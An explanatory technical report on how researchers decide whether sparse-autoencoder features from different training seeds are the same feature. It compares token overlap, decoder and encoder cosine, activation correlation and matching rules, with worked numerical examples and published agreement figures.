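# When token overlap and decoder direction disagree about whether two training runs learned the same feature

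## What does it mean for two training runs to learn the same feature?

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from the thousands it has learned. Each learned unit is called a feature, and the full set from one training run is called a dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as animal nouns or percent signs. Researchers use features to identify what a model represents, watch for particular content and edit the model's behaviour.

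A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed, and got substantially different sets of features. The size of the difference depends on what counts as the same feature, and researchers use several criteria for that.

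The choice of measure can reverse the answer for a single pair of features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries from three seeds on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Feature 5107 in one run responds to sentence-ending punctuation and the token before it. Its counterpart in another run, feature 6110, shows the same pattern in the texts that activate it most, so the two count as the same feature by that measure. But the directions they add to the activation vector are about 49 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.65, so they fall short of the 0.7 minimum commonly used to match features across seeds.

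Both answers can be disputed. Choi and colleagues inferred the shared pattern from sample contexts, without computing an overlap score. The cosine falls just below the threshold and is far above the near-zero value typical of two random directions in 768 dimensions. In the third run, the counterpart of feature 5107 has a cosine of 0.79. Choi and colleagues use the mean cosine over both runs to count consistent features, and that mean is 0.72, which is high enough for the feature to pass.

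Which answer matters depends on how the feature will be used. If the goal is to name features, the label "end of sentence" can probably carry over from 5107 to 6110. If the goal is to detect whenever 5107 is active, 6110 has to be active in the same places, including the many weaker activations that a list of top texts leaves out. If the goal is to edit the model, the angle between the two directions is a problem, because subtracting one unit of 6110's direction removes 0.65 of a unit along 5107's direction and also shifts the activation vector by 0.76 of a unit at right angles to 5107's direction.

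### What an SAE computes

Write x for an activation vector with n entries, and m for the number of features in the dictionary. The SAE computes

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and training lowers the average, over many token positions, of the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + αR(z).

The top line is the encoder. The matrix W has one row wᵢ per feature, the vector b has one bias bᵢ per feature, and σ is a sparsity rule that leaves most entries of z at zero. The entry zᵢ is feature i's code, a nonnegative number that measures how active the feature is at that token position. The next line is the decoder. Column dᵢ of the matrix D is the decoder direction of feature i, usually of length one, and c is a bias that all features share. The reconstruction x̂ should be close to x, and the squared distance between them is the reconstruction loss. R(z) is an optional penalty on dense codes,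 and α ≥ 0 sets its weight.

In the ReLU variant with an L1 penalty, σ replaces negative values with zero and R(z) is the sum of the codes. Penalizing this sum pushes weak codes to zero. In the TopK variant, σ keeps the k largest values at each token position and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used k = 64 with 16,384 features in its main experiment.

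A feature therefore has two parts. The encoder row and bias largely determine when it is active and how strongly, while the decoder direction dᵢ determines what it adds to the reconstruction, zᵢdᵢ. The two parts are trained together but don't necessarily match. Under TopK, a feature's code also depends on the other features competing to be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a resulting failure in which a feature has the right decoder direction, but its encoder row almost never places it in the top k. The dictionaries containing features 5107 and 6110 probably have no encoder rows. About 112 of their features are active per token, which fits ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, better than it fits their standard SAEs. ConSDL keeps the decoder and solves for the codes separately on each input.

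### Why features need a matching

The feature numbers 5107 and 6110 are arbitrary. If we shuffle the rows of a trained SAE's W together with their biases, and shuffle the columns of D in the same way, the decoder adds the same terms in a different order, so the SAE's output doesn't change. Because of this permutation symmetry, feature 12 of one run need not correspond to feature 12 of another, even if the two runs learned identical features. Fixing the decoder directions to length one removes a second symmetry, in which a longer direction can be offset by a smaller code.

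The two runs being compared must start from independent seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an earlier success in aligning features across adjacent layers of those SAEs probably depended on the shared seed.

To compare two runs, then, researchers first need a rule that gives each feature a partner. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature of run A the most similar feature of run B, and several features may share a partner. One-to-one matching allows no sharing: it picks the pairing with the largest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose that two runs have three features each, with these invented similarities:

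| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.40; swapping the partners of A1 and A2 would reduce the total to 2.15. With a threshold of 0.7, A2 counts as having reappeared under nearest-neighbour matching (0.90) but not under one-to-one matching (0.60). One-to-one matching can also pair a feature with one that isn't its closest match. If the similarity of A1 and B2 were 0.80 instead of 0.40, the best total would be 2.55, with A1 paired with B2 and A2 with B1, even though A1 would still be closest to B1.

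Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem in *Convergent Learning* when they matched units between image classifiers. Where one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave a unit different partners, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggested that one network might use six filters for human faces and another might use five. One-to-one matching would then pair five of the six with counterparts and the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. Nearest-neighbour matching avoids that, but it hides the difference in number, and its result depends on which run the matching starts from.

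For SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching has mattered little so far. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching pairs most features with their nearest neighbour anyway, and that the share of features counted as recurring hardly changes between the rules. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour with Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped almost completely, with an intersection over union of 0.978. Both checks used cosines between directions, so they do not show that the rules would agree as well on token overlaps, where many features could tie.

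Both rules also assume that each feature has one partner, which is often wrong because a feature in one run may correspond to several narrower ones in another. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) therefore match each feature to several partners using optimal transport, a method for moving quantities between two sets as efficiently as possible. Here the quantity is each feature's share of the dictionary's total energy, where a feature's energy is its mean squared code. They trained small dictionaries on a model of children's stories and highlighted a pair of features from different seeds whose top tokens both include "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about family, 98.75% of the smaller feature's energy was matched to the larger feature, but this made up only 54.76% of the larger feature's energy. The larger feature therefore has about 1.8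 times the energy share of the smaller, a difference that can't be seen from their shared top tokens.

### Three senses of "same"

Paulo and Belrose call the learned unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. They then assume that two latents matched by their method refer to some shared concept. That is a reasonable convention for counting, but it decides by definition the question on which the measures disagree. This report follows the more common usage, in which "feature" means the learned unit, with its encoder row, bias and decoder direction, and "concept" means whatever in the model or the text the unit may represent. Under this usage, two features can match even if no one has shown that they represent the same concept.

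"The same feature" can mean that two features respond to the same inputs. Token overlap and activation correlation are both evidence of this. Token overlap is the share of token types that the two features' strongest activations have in common, and activation correlation compares the features' codes over the same token positions. "The same feature" can also mean that both features write the same direction into the activation vector, which decoder cosine measures. A third meaning is that both have the same effect on the model, so removing either one changes the model's output in nearly the same way.

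Agreement in one sense does not imply agreement in another. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that SAEs can reconstruct their inputs perfectly and still contain a pair of features that have identical directions but are never active together. They also proved the reverse, that a pair can have proportional codes on every input while their directions are at right angles. These proofs don't establish how common such pairs are in trained dictionaries.

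Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, deliberately constructed pairs of features with identical decoder directions. He copied SAEs trained on vision models, kept every decoder direction, and shuffled the encoder rows and biases among the features, so each feature and its match in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly one. For all 640 pairs tested, removing a feature from the model changed the output in a clearly different way from removing its match.

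Inputs and direction together come closer to determining a feature's effect, since they determine what it adds at its own layer, but later layers can still magnify a small difference. Among the trained pairs, Li found one that agreed well at the layer where he removed the features, with an error of 0.178 against a tolerance of 0.25, but disagreed at the model's output, where the error was 0.451. The disagreement persisted on images he had not used to select the pair. He had searched for such cases among thousands of pairs, so this one shows that the gap exists but is little evidence of how often it occurs. Suvorikova and colleagues showed that the opposite can also happen, with later layers turning two perpendicular directions into the same change in output.

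### How decoder cosine became the usual measure

Researchers first compared features by their activations. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random starts and paired their units by the correlation of their activations over the ImageNet validation images. Separately trained networks don't share a set of axes, so their directions can't be compared directly, but their activations on the same images can. Anthropic's 2023 paper on dictionary learning, *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied activation correlation to SAE features, though Suvorikova and colleagues also cite it for comparison by decoder direction. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model do share a space, and later work has mostly compared their decoder directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, preferred decoder cosine because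 it takes less compute and captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses decoder weights to match features across layers because correlations need a lot of data and decoder weights need none. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which also compares features in different layers, points out that a high decoder cosine does not test whether two features are active on the same tokens.

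## How are token overlap, decoder cosine and activation correlation computed?

Decoder and encoder cosine need only the weights of the two SAEs. Activation correlation needs the codes of both features at every position of a corpus. Token overlap also needs a corpus, but uses only the tokens at which each feature is most active. In the formulas below, a feature has encoder row w, bias b, decoder direction d and code z(t) at token position t. Its candidate partner in another run has w′, b′, d′ and z′(t).

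### Token overlap

The researcher runs a corpus through the model and both SAEs and records the n positions where each feature's code is highest. Reducing those positions to token types gives a set T for one feature and a set T′ for the other. The overlap is the Jaccard index of the sets, which is the number of types in both divided by the number in either:

token overlap = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

For example, {" bank", " loan", " credit"} and {" bank", " loan", " shore"} share two of four token types, so their overlap is 0.5.

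The result depends on n, which has no standard value. A short list covers only a feature's strongest activations, which can be about a much narrower topic than the rest. In a news classifier studied in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest activations were about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were about international conflict in general. A top-10 list would match it with any feature for nuclear weapons, but a top-1,000 list might not. Short lists also cover few of a typical feature's activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports a median firing rate of 0.8 to 1.0% for features with no counterpart in a standard SAE. At 0.8%, a feature is active on about 1,000 of the 128,000 test tokens, so its top 20 are 2% of its activations. These features also fired on varied tokens, with a median entropy of about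 7.9 bits, the same as for 240 equally common types.

Reducing positions to a set also discards counts and ranks. Suppose 99 of one feature's top 100 activations are on " bank" and one is on " loan", and the other feature has the reverse. Both sets are {" bank", " loan"}, so the overlap is 1. A weighted version avoids this by giving each type a weight in each list, then dividing the sum of each type's smaller weight by the sum of each type's larger weight. With counts as weights, the overlap falls to (1 + 1)/(99 + 99), or 0.01. Weights can also follow rank, such as 1 for the top type, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Two lists with the same three types in opposite order then score 0.47 instead of 1.

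Tokenizers usually treat " bank", "bank" and " Bank" as different types, so many researchers would want to merge case and spacing before computing overlap. The lists {" bank", " Bank"} and {"bank", " BANK"} have an overlap of 0 before merging and 1 after it. But merging can remove a real difference. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in different layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They found two features that differ partly in capitalization: one detects "special" in several contexts, and a later one focuses on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official.

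Token overlap also depends on the corpus. A feature for river banks may have no strong activations in financial news, so its top list there will contain only weak ones. Both features therefore have to be run on the same text, and the measured overlap applies to that kind of text.

Comparing written descriptions of features is a looser form of lexical comparison, because a language model usually writes the descriptions from the features' top activations. Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for panic through six layers. Its activations in layers 3 and 4 had a correlation of 0.99, but GPT-3.5 described it as "feelings of fear or distress" in layer 3 and "a sense of urgency or crisis" in layer 4. Different descriptions are therefore weak evidence that two features differ.

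### Decoder and encoder cosine

The two geometric measures are

decoder cosine = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

encoder cosine = w · w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

where the dot is the inner product and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. Both range from −1 to 1. When decoder directions have length one, decoder cosine is just the inner product.

Some researchers use the signed decoder cosine and others its absolute value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the largest signed cosine and counts a feature as shared at 0.7 or above, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses the largest absolute cosine and a threshold of 0.9. Choi and colleagues also pair features by absolute cosine. The choice affects only pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The signed version is right for an ordinary SAE because its codes are never negative,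 so features with directions d and −d always push the activation vector in opposite directions. The absolute version suits methods that allow negative codes, where reversing both the direction and the code leaves the contribution unchanged.

Encoder cosine reflects when a feature is active better than decoder cosine does, but it omits the bias and, under TopK, the competition from other features. Two features can have identical encoder rows and very different firing rates if one bias is much lower.

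Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if its encoder cosine and decoder cosine with its partner both exceed 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, scored the same dictionaries with and without the encoder condition. They trained SAEs from three seeds on images of handwritten digits. With a standard initialization and no weight penalty, 48% of features had an absolute decoder cosine above 0.7 with a feature in another run. Only 1.7% passed the stricter test, in which one-to-one matchings by encoder and by decoder must give the same partner and both cosines must exceed 0.7. So a percentage of "shared features" means little unless we know which rule produced it.

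Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is a weaker result than it may appear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the two matchings can select the same partner while both cosines remain moderate.

Decoder cosine can also be low for reasons unrelated to the concept. In one setting, Mendoza-Smith's SAEs allow each decoder direction only 7 nonzero entries out of 512. If a direction in an ordinary SAE has equal weight on all 512 entries, its cosine with one of these sparse directions can't exceed √(7/512), or about 0.12, even if the two features are active at exactly the same positions. Mendoza-Smith therefore compared these features by when they fire.

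### Activation correlation

Run both SAEs on the same text, so that each position gives a pair of codes, z(t) and z′(t). The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (z − z̄)(z′ − z̄′) / √( Σ (z − z̄)² · Σ (z′ − z̄′)² )

where the sums run over positions and z̄ and z̄′ are the mean codes. The code cosine leaves out the means:

code cosine = Σ z z′ / √( Σ z² · Σ z′² )

Because codes are nonnegative, the code cosine lies between 0 and 1, while r can be negative.

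Pearson correlation and code cosine nearly agree for features that are rarely active, because their means are close to zero, but not for features that are often active. Suppose two features are each active at a random share p of positions, independently and always with the same strength. Their Pearson correlation is 0 on average, but their code cosine is p, so two unrelated features that are each active half the time would have a code cosine of 0.5. This probably explains part of a contrast in *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026), which tracks the features of single SAEs during training. Yang matched each SAE's codes before training to its codes after training. The average cosine was 0.13 for a TopK SAE with 64 of 2,048 features active per token, and 0.68 for a ReLU SAE in which about half the features were active.

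A threshold on code cosine is also more lenient than it seems. Suvorikova and colleagues analyze a feature that splits into several parts, each of which copies the original's code on some inputs and is inactive on the rest. If a part accounts for a share s of the original's energy (its mean squared code), its code cosine with the original is √s. A part with half the original's energy therefore scores 0.71 and would pass a threshold of 0.7.

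The Jaccard index of firing positions uses only whether each feature is active:

firing Jaccard = (positions where both are active) / (positions where at least one is active)

For the half-copy above, this index is 0.5 if the energy is spread evenly over positions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the related F1 score, which equals 2J/(1 + J) for a Jaccard index of J. A Jaccard index of 0.5 becomes an F1 of 0.67, so the same threshold is easier to pass with F1. Peng and colleagues also count the learned feature as active only above a cutoff, which they choose to give the best score. With a cutoff above zero, weak activations don't count against a match.

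Balcells and colleagues also split the firing Jaccard for two features, A and B, into two one-way scores, the share of A's active positions where B is also active and the share of B's active positions where A is also active. If B is active at half of A's positions and nowhere else, the scores are 0.5 and 1. The score of 1 shows that B is active only where A is, which can't be inferred from the Jaccard index of 0.5 alone.

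Two dictionaries of 24,576 features each, the size Balcells and colleagues used, have 604 million possible pairs to correlate. Choi and colleagues avoid most of this work by pairing features by decoder direction, then correlating the codes of only the matched pairs on a fixed sample of tokens. The score therefore covers only pairs with similar directions. If a feature's best match by activation has a different direction, the two may never be compared. Choi and colleagues tested this on an image model by also pairing features by how strongly they responded to each of 50,000 images. Their ranking of SAE types stayed the same, though this doesn't show that the two methods chose the same pairs. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physical equations, also pairs features by decoder direction and reports activation correlation separately, because the two measures can behave differently.

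Measuring activation correlation reliably for rare features takes a lot of text. If two features are each active only once, at the same position, their correlation is 1. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations may be spurious when a pair is active together at fewer than about ten positions. They used 10 million tokens, and increasing this to 100 million barely changed their similarity scores overall. Positions within one document also resemble each other, so a thousand activations from one long article are weaker evidence than a thousand from separate texts. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore average within each document first, so that long and short documents count equally, and they resample whole documents to estimate the uncertainty.

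### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | Token types at the strongest activations | Context, weak activations and decoder direction |
| Decoder cosine | Directions added to the reconstruction | When the feature is active and how strongly |
| Encoder cosine | Encoder rows | Bias, competition from other features and decoder direction |
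| Pearson correlation, code cosine | Codes at the same positions | Decoder direction, and any text outside the corpus |
| Firing Jaccard | Positions where each feature is active | Strength of activation, decoder direction, and any text outside the corpus |

In trained SAEs, decoder cosine can be high for two features that rarely or never fire together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports two features of a single SAE on Pythia-160M with a decoder cosine of 0.759, above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. One is active on "they" and the other on "he/she", and the two were never active at the same position in the evaluation text. An SAE on Gemma-2-2B, another open model, has a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.794 and a firing Jaccard of 0.088. Both features of each pair come from the same SAE, so these examples don't show how often runs from different seeds produce such a mismatch, but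 they do show that a threshold of 0.7 can match features for different pronouns.

Yang found a similar gap when comparing an untrained SAE with 2,048 features to the finished one. The mean cosine between their matched decoder directions was 0.895, which would suggest that most of the dictionary existed before training began. The codes changed far more, at least in the TopK SAE, where their matched cosine started at 0.13.

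### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. The first example has eight token positions. Feature A responds to banks that hold money, and feature B responds to riverbanks.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | " bank" | " bank" | " loan" | " bank" | " bank" | " shore" | " of" | " and" |
| Context | money | money | money | river | river | river | other | other |
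| Code of A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Features A and B each have their two strongest activations on " bank", so both token sets are {" bank"} and the top-two token overlap is 1. But A and B are never active together, so every product z z′ is zero, and both the code cosine and the firing Jaccard are 0.

Each feature has a mean code of 10/8 = 1.25. The covariance is 0 − 1.25² = −1.56 and each variance is 42/8 − 1.25² = 3.69, so the Pearson correlation is r = −1.56/3.69 = −0.42. We can infer little about the features from the negative sign. If we add 92 positions where neither feature is active, r rises to −0.02, while the code cosine and the firing Jaccard stay at 0. The token overlap depends instead on n, the number of top activations used. With n = 3, the sets are {" bank", " loan"} and {" bank", " shore"}, and the overlap falls from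 1 to 0.33.

The second example has 100 positions. Both features are active at the same six positions, which hold six different words, and inactive at the other 94.

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Code of B | 7 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 8 |

A's top three are words 1, 2 and 3, and B's are words 6, 5 and 4, so their top-three token overlap is 0. But the codes agree closely over the whole text. Σ z z′ is 334, Σ z² is 355 and Σ z′² is 338.2, so the code cosine is 334/√(355 × 338.2) = 0.96. Subtracting the means, which are both 0.45, gives a Pearson correlation that also rounds to 0.96. The firing Jaccard is 1.

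The correlation is high only because both features are active at the same six positions and inactive elsewhere. Over those six positions alone, r is exactly −1, because B's code rises by 0.2 whenever A's falls by 1. A and B are therefore interchangeable for detecting whether either word group is present, but not for using the size of the code to judge how well a word fits, because they rank the words in opposite order.

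| Measure | Example 1: " bank" | Example 2: six words |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 1 (top two), 0.33 (top three) | 0 (top three), 1 (top six) |
| Code cosine | 0 | 0.96 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.42 | 0.96 |
| Firing Jaccard | 0 | 1 |

Neither example says anything about decoder cosine. We could give A and B any two directions without changing a number in the table.

### Chance levels for lexical scores

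A score needs a null baseline, the value that features with no real correspondence would get. For decoder cosine, this baseline can be computed from random directions. For lexical scores, it depends on how common the tokens are and is easy to set too low.

Yang computes a related score, part-of-speech purity, by taking the 100 tokens that activate a feature most, labeling each with one of 15 parts of speech, and recording the share that have the most common label. A feature whose top tokens include 60 nouns has a purity of 0.60. A feature with no preference would score about 0.22, rather than 1/15 (0.067).

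There are two reasons for this. Purity is the share of the largest class, whichever class that is. Even if all 15 classes were equally common, the largest class's share in a random draw of 100 tokens would average 0.115. The classes are also far from equally common, since nouns make up 21% of Yang's evaluation text, so a random draw of 100 tokens will usually contain about 21 nouns. Yang estimated the chance level by drawing repeatedly from the text and got 0.217, with 90% of draws between 0.17 and 0.28.

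The median feature in Yang's ReLU SAEs had a purity of 0.33, which is five times the naive baseline of 0.067 but only one and a half times the corrected baseline. The median for the TopK SAE was 0.56, which is well above chance on either baseline.

The same problem affects token overlap, because a few types make up much of any text. If a type accounts for a share p of all tokens, a random list of n tokens includes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and two independent lists both include it with the square of that probability. Summing these squares over all types gives the expected number of types that two random lists share.

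A baseline that treats every vocabulary item as equally likely can underestimate the token overlap expected by chance by a factor of about a hundred. In an invented corpus, 20 frequent types, such as " the" and the comma, each make up 2% of the tokens, and 50,000 rare types share the remaining 60% equally. Two random lists of 100 tokens would have about 15 types in common, nearly all of them frequent, and a token overlap of about 0.11. With lists of 10 tokens, the overlap would be about 0.04. If the corpus instead had 50,000 equally common types, two lists of 100 tokens would have an overlap of only 0.001.

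Features aren't random samples of text, so this calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't give the right baseline for a particular dictionary. It also understates the problem in one respect. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) notes that function words are frequent enough for several features in one SAE to share their representation. Those features may all have the same word at the top of their lists but respond to it in different contexts. A match on " of" is therefore weak evidence of a shared feature, much weaker than a match on a rare name.

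A better baseline scores pairs of unrelated features whose top tokens are about equally common. Mendoza-Smith did the equivalent for firing positions, comparing each feature with 20 random sets of positions of the same size. Such a baseline matters most for features that fire often. Two independent features have an expected firing Jaccard of about 0.005 if each fires at 1% of positions, but about 0.19 if each fires at 32.5%. Mendoza-Smith counted a feature as new if its best firing Jaccard with the standard SAE was below 0.1, so a feature that fires a third of the time could avoid that label by chance. Another check is to group features by token frequency and see whether a result holds in each group, as Yang did with five groups.

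The baseline must also repeat any search that produced the match, because the highest overlap among thousands of candidates will be well above the overlap of a random pair. Even then, using the same data to match features and to score them can create agreement. Yang paired features from early in training with features from the finished SAE by the similarity of their activations, then correlated the paired features' purities. The correlation was about 0.30 at step 46 of 20,000, when the features were still essentially random. Purity depends on the same activations that determined the pairs, so features with similar purity tended to be paired anyway. When Yang instead tracked each feature by its index within the run, the early correlation fell to 0.03.

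*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports two baselines for a lexical score. The study trained SAEs from three seeds on the vectors that a language model, Qwen3.5-2B, uses to score each possible next token. Each SAE assigns groups of related tokens to a given word. The researchers took the tokens that two runs agreed on and measured how many the third run recovered. For the smaller dictionaries, it recovered 72%, compared with 1.8% for groups that belonged to unrelated words. Looking up the word's nearest neighbours among the model's own vectors, without an SAE, recovered 43%. Much of the agreement between seeds on these tokens could therefore come from similarities already present in the model's vocabulary. The 72% applies only to tokens on which two runs had already agreed, and the full groups varied more from run to run.

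## How much do runs agree when features are compared by direction?

Published figures for agreement by direction range from about 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies used different SAEs and matching rules, and some report a share of features while others report an average cosine. In all of them, some features appear in nearly every run and others in almost none.

### The share of features that two runs have in common

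Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. They trained each one on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their features.

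The matched cosines form two clusters. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the other pairs averaged 0.33. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose did this work, justified the 0.7 threshold in a blog post by noting that it removes over 99% of the features on which the matchings disagree. It probably also removes many on which they agree, because the average for those is barely above 0.7.

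A feature with no partner in one run might still have one in another, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total. About 35% of a run's features had no partner in any of the other eight runs. If every feature independently had a 42% chance of a partner in each run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have none in all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they reappear. The 35% that never reappear make up about three-fifths of the 58% that are unmatched in a typical pair of runs. The other 65% of features have a partner in about two-thirds of the other runs, on average.

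The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, although nine runs are weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred.

Agreement was lower on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, where two runs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Dictionary width also differed in this comparison, and within Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Having more active features per token also lowered the fraction shared, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, had reported that different seeds shared over 90% of their features.

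### How often a single feature reappears

Two runs show whether a feature reappeared once. To estimate how often it reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, the running total that each layer of the model adds to. Each SAE had 16,384 features with 64 active per token, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order. One run serves as the anchor. The reappearance probability of its feature i is

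pᵢ = Pr( maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7 )

where d′ⱼ ranges over the decoder directions of a new run. The estimate is the share of the 95 other runs in which some direction passes the threshold:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

Each run either contains a match or doesn't, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of p̂ᵢ is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/95), which is at most about 0.05. With eight other runs, the standard error could be as high as 0.18, and a feature that reappears in three-quarters of runs would have a 10% chance of appearing in all eight and looking perfectly stable.

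Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). In their main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The mean of p̂ᵢ was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% must have matches in 59% to 67% of runs on average.

This mean of 0.75 is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because averaging p̂ᵢ over features gives the average share of features that have a match in another run. The stable share of 52% is based on a stricter criterion. The gap between 75% and 42% has several possible causes. Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder cosine to pass, and an encoder condition can remove many matches, as it did for Jedryszek and Crook. Their dictionaries were also half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different model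 and a different place in it. Nearest-neighbour matching explains little of the gap, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same result.

A match at a cosine of 0.7 is also loose. The angle is about 46 degrees, so two features can each match a third while being at right angles to each other. A stable feature has a partner with a similar direction in nearly every run, but those partners need not match one another. At a threshold of 0.9, two features that match a third have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other.

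Raising the threshold lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but it doesn't change how the types rank. The table gives some of their results at a threshold of 0.7. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate cutoff for each feature and sets the feature's code to zero below it.

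| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAEs are much more stable than the TopK SAEs but reconstruct the activations less well. With a similar number of active features, the explained variance is 0.833 for ReLU and 0.892 for TopK. Among the TopK SAEs, better reconstruction also comes with less stability. But the tradeoff differs between architectures. JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the explained variance of TopK with 80, and has a third as many unstable features.

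### Average cosines and PW-MCC

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that SAEs can be highly consistent if researchers choose the architecture and training settings well, and that every new SAE method should come with a consistency score. Theirs is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of m features it is

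PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))|

where π ranges over all one-to-one matchings. It is the average absolute decoder cosine after the best one-to-one matching, and despite its name it involves no correlation of activations. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average it over all pairs.

In a comparison of seven types of SAE trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens, TopK reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Each type's score was the highest from several training settings, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve, not what to expect from an untuned SAE.

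The same average cosine can go with different shares of features passing a threshold, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features reappeared. With a threshold of 0.7, all features pass if every matched pair has a cosine of 0.80. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.60, the average is still 0.80, but only half the features pass. If every pair has a cosine of 0.69, the average is only 0.11 lower, but no features pass.

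In one pair of Song and colleagues' TopK SAE runs, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and about 8% had one below 0.34. With an average cosine of 0.80, the share above 0.7 could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The lower end is close to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, and the upper end is about twice that.

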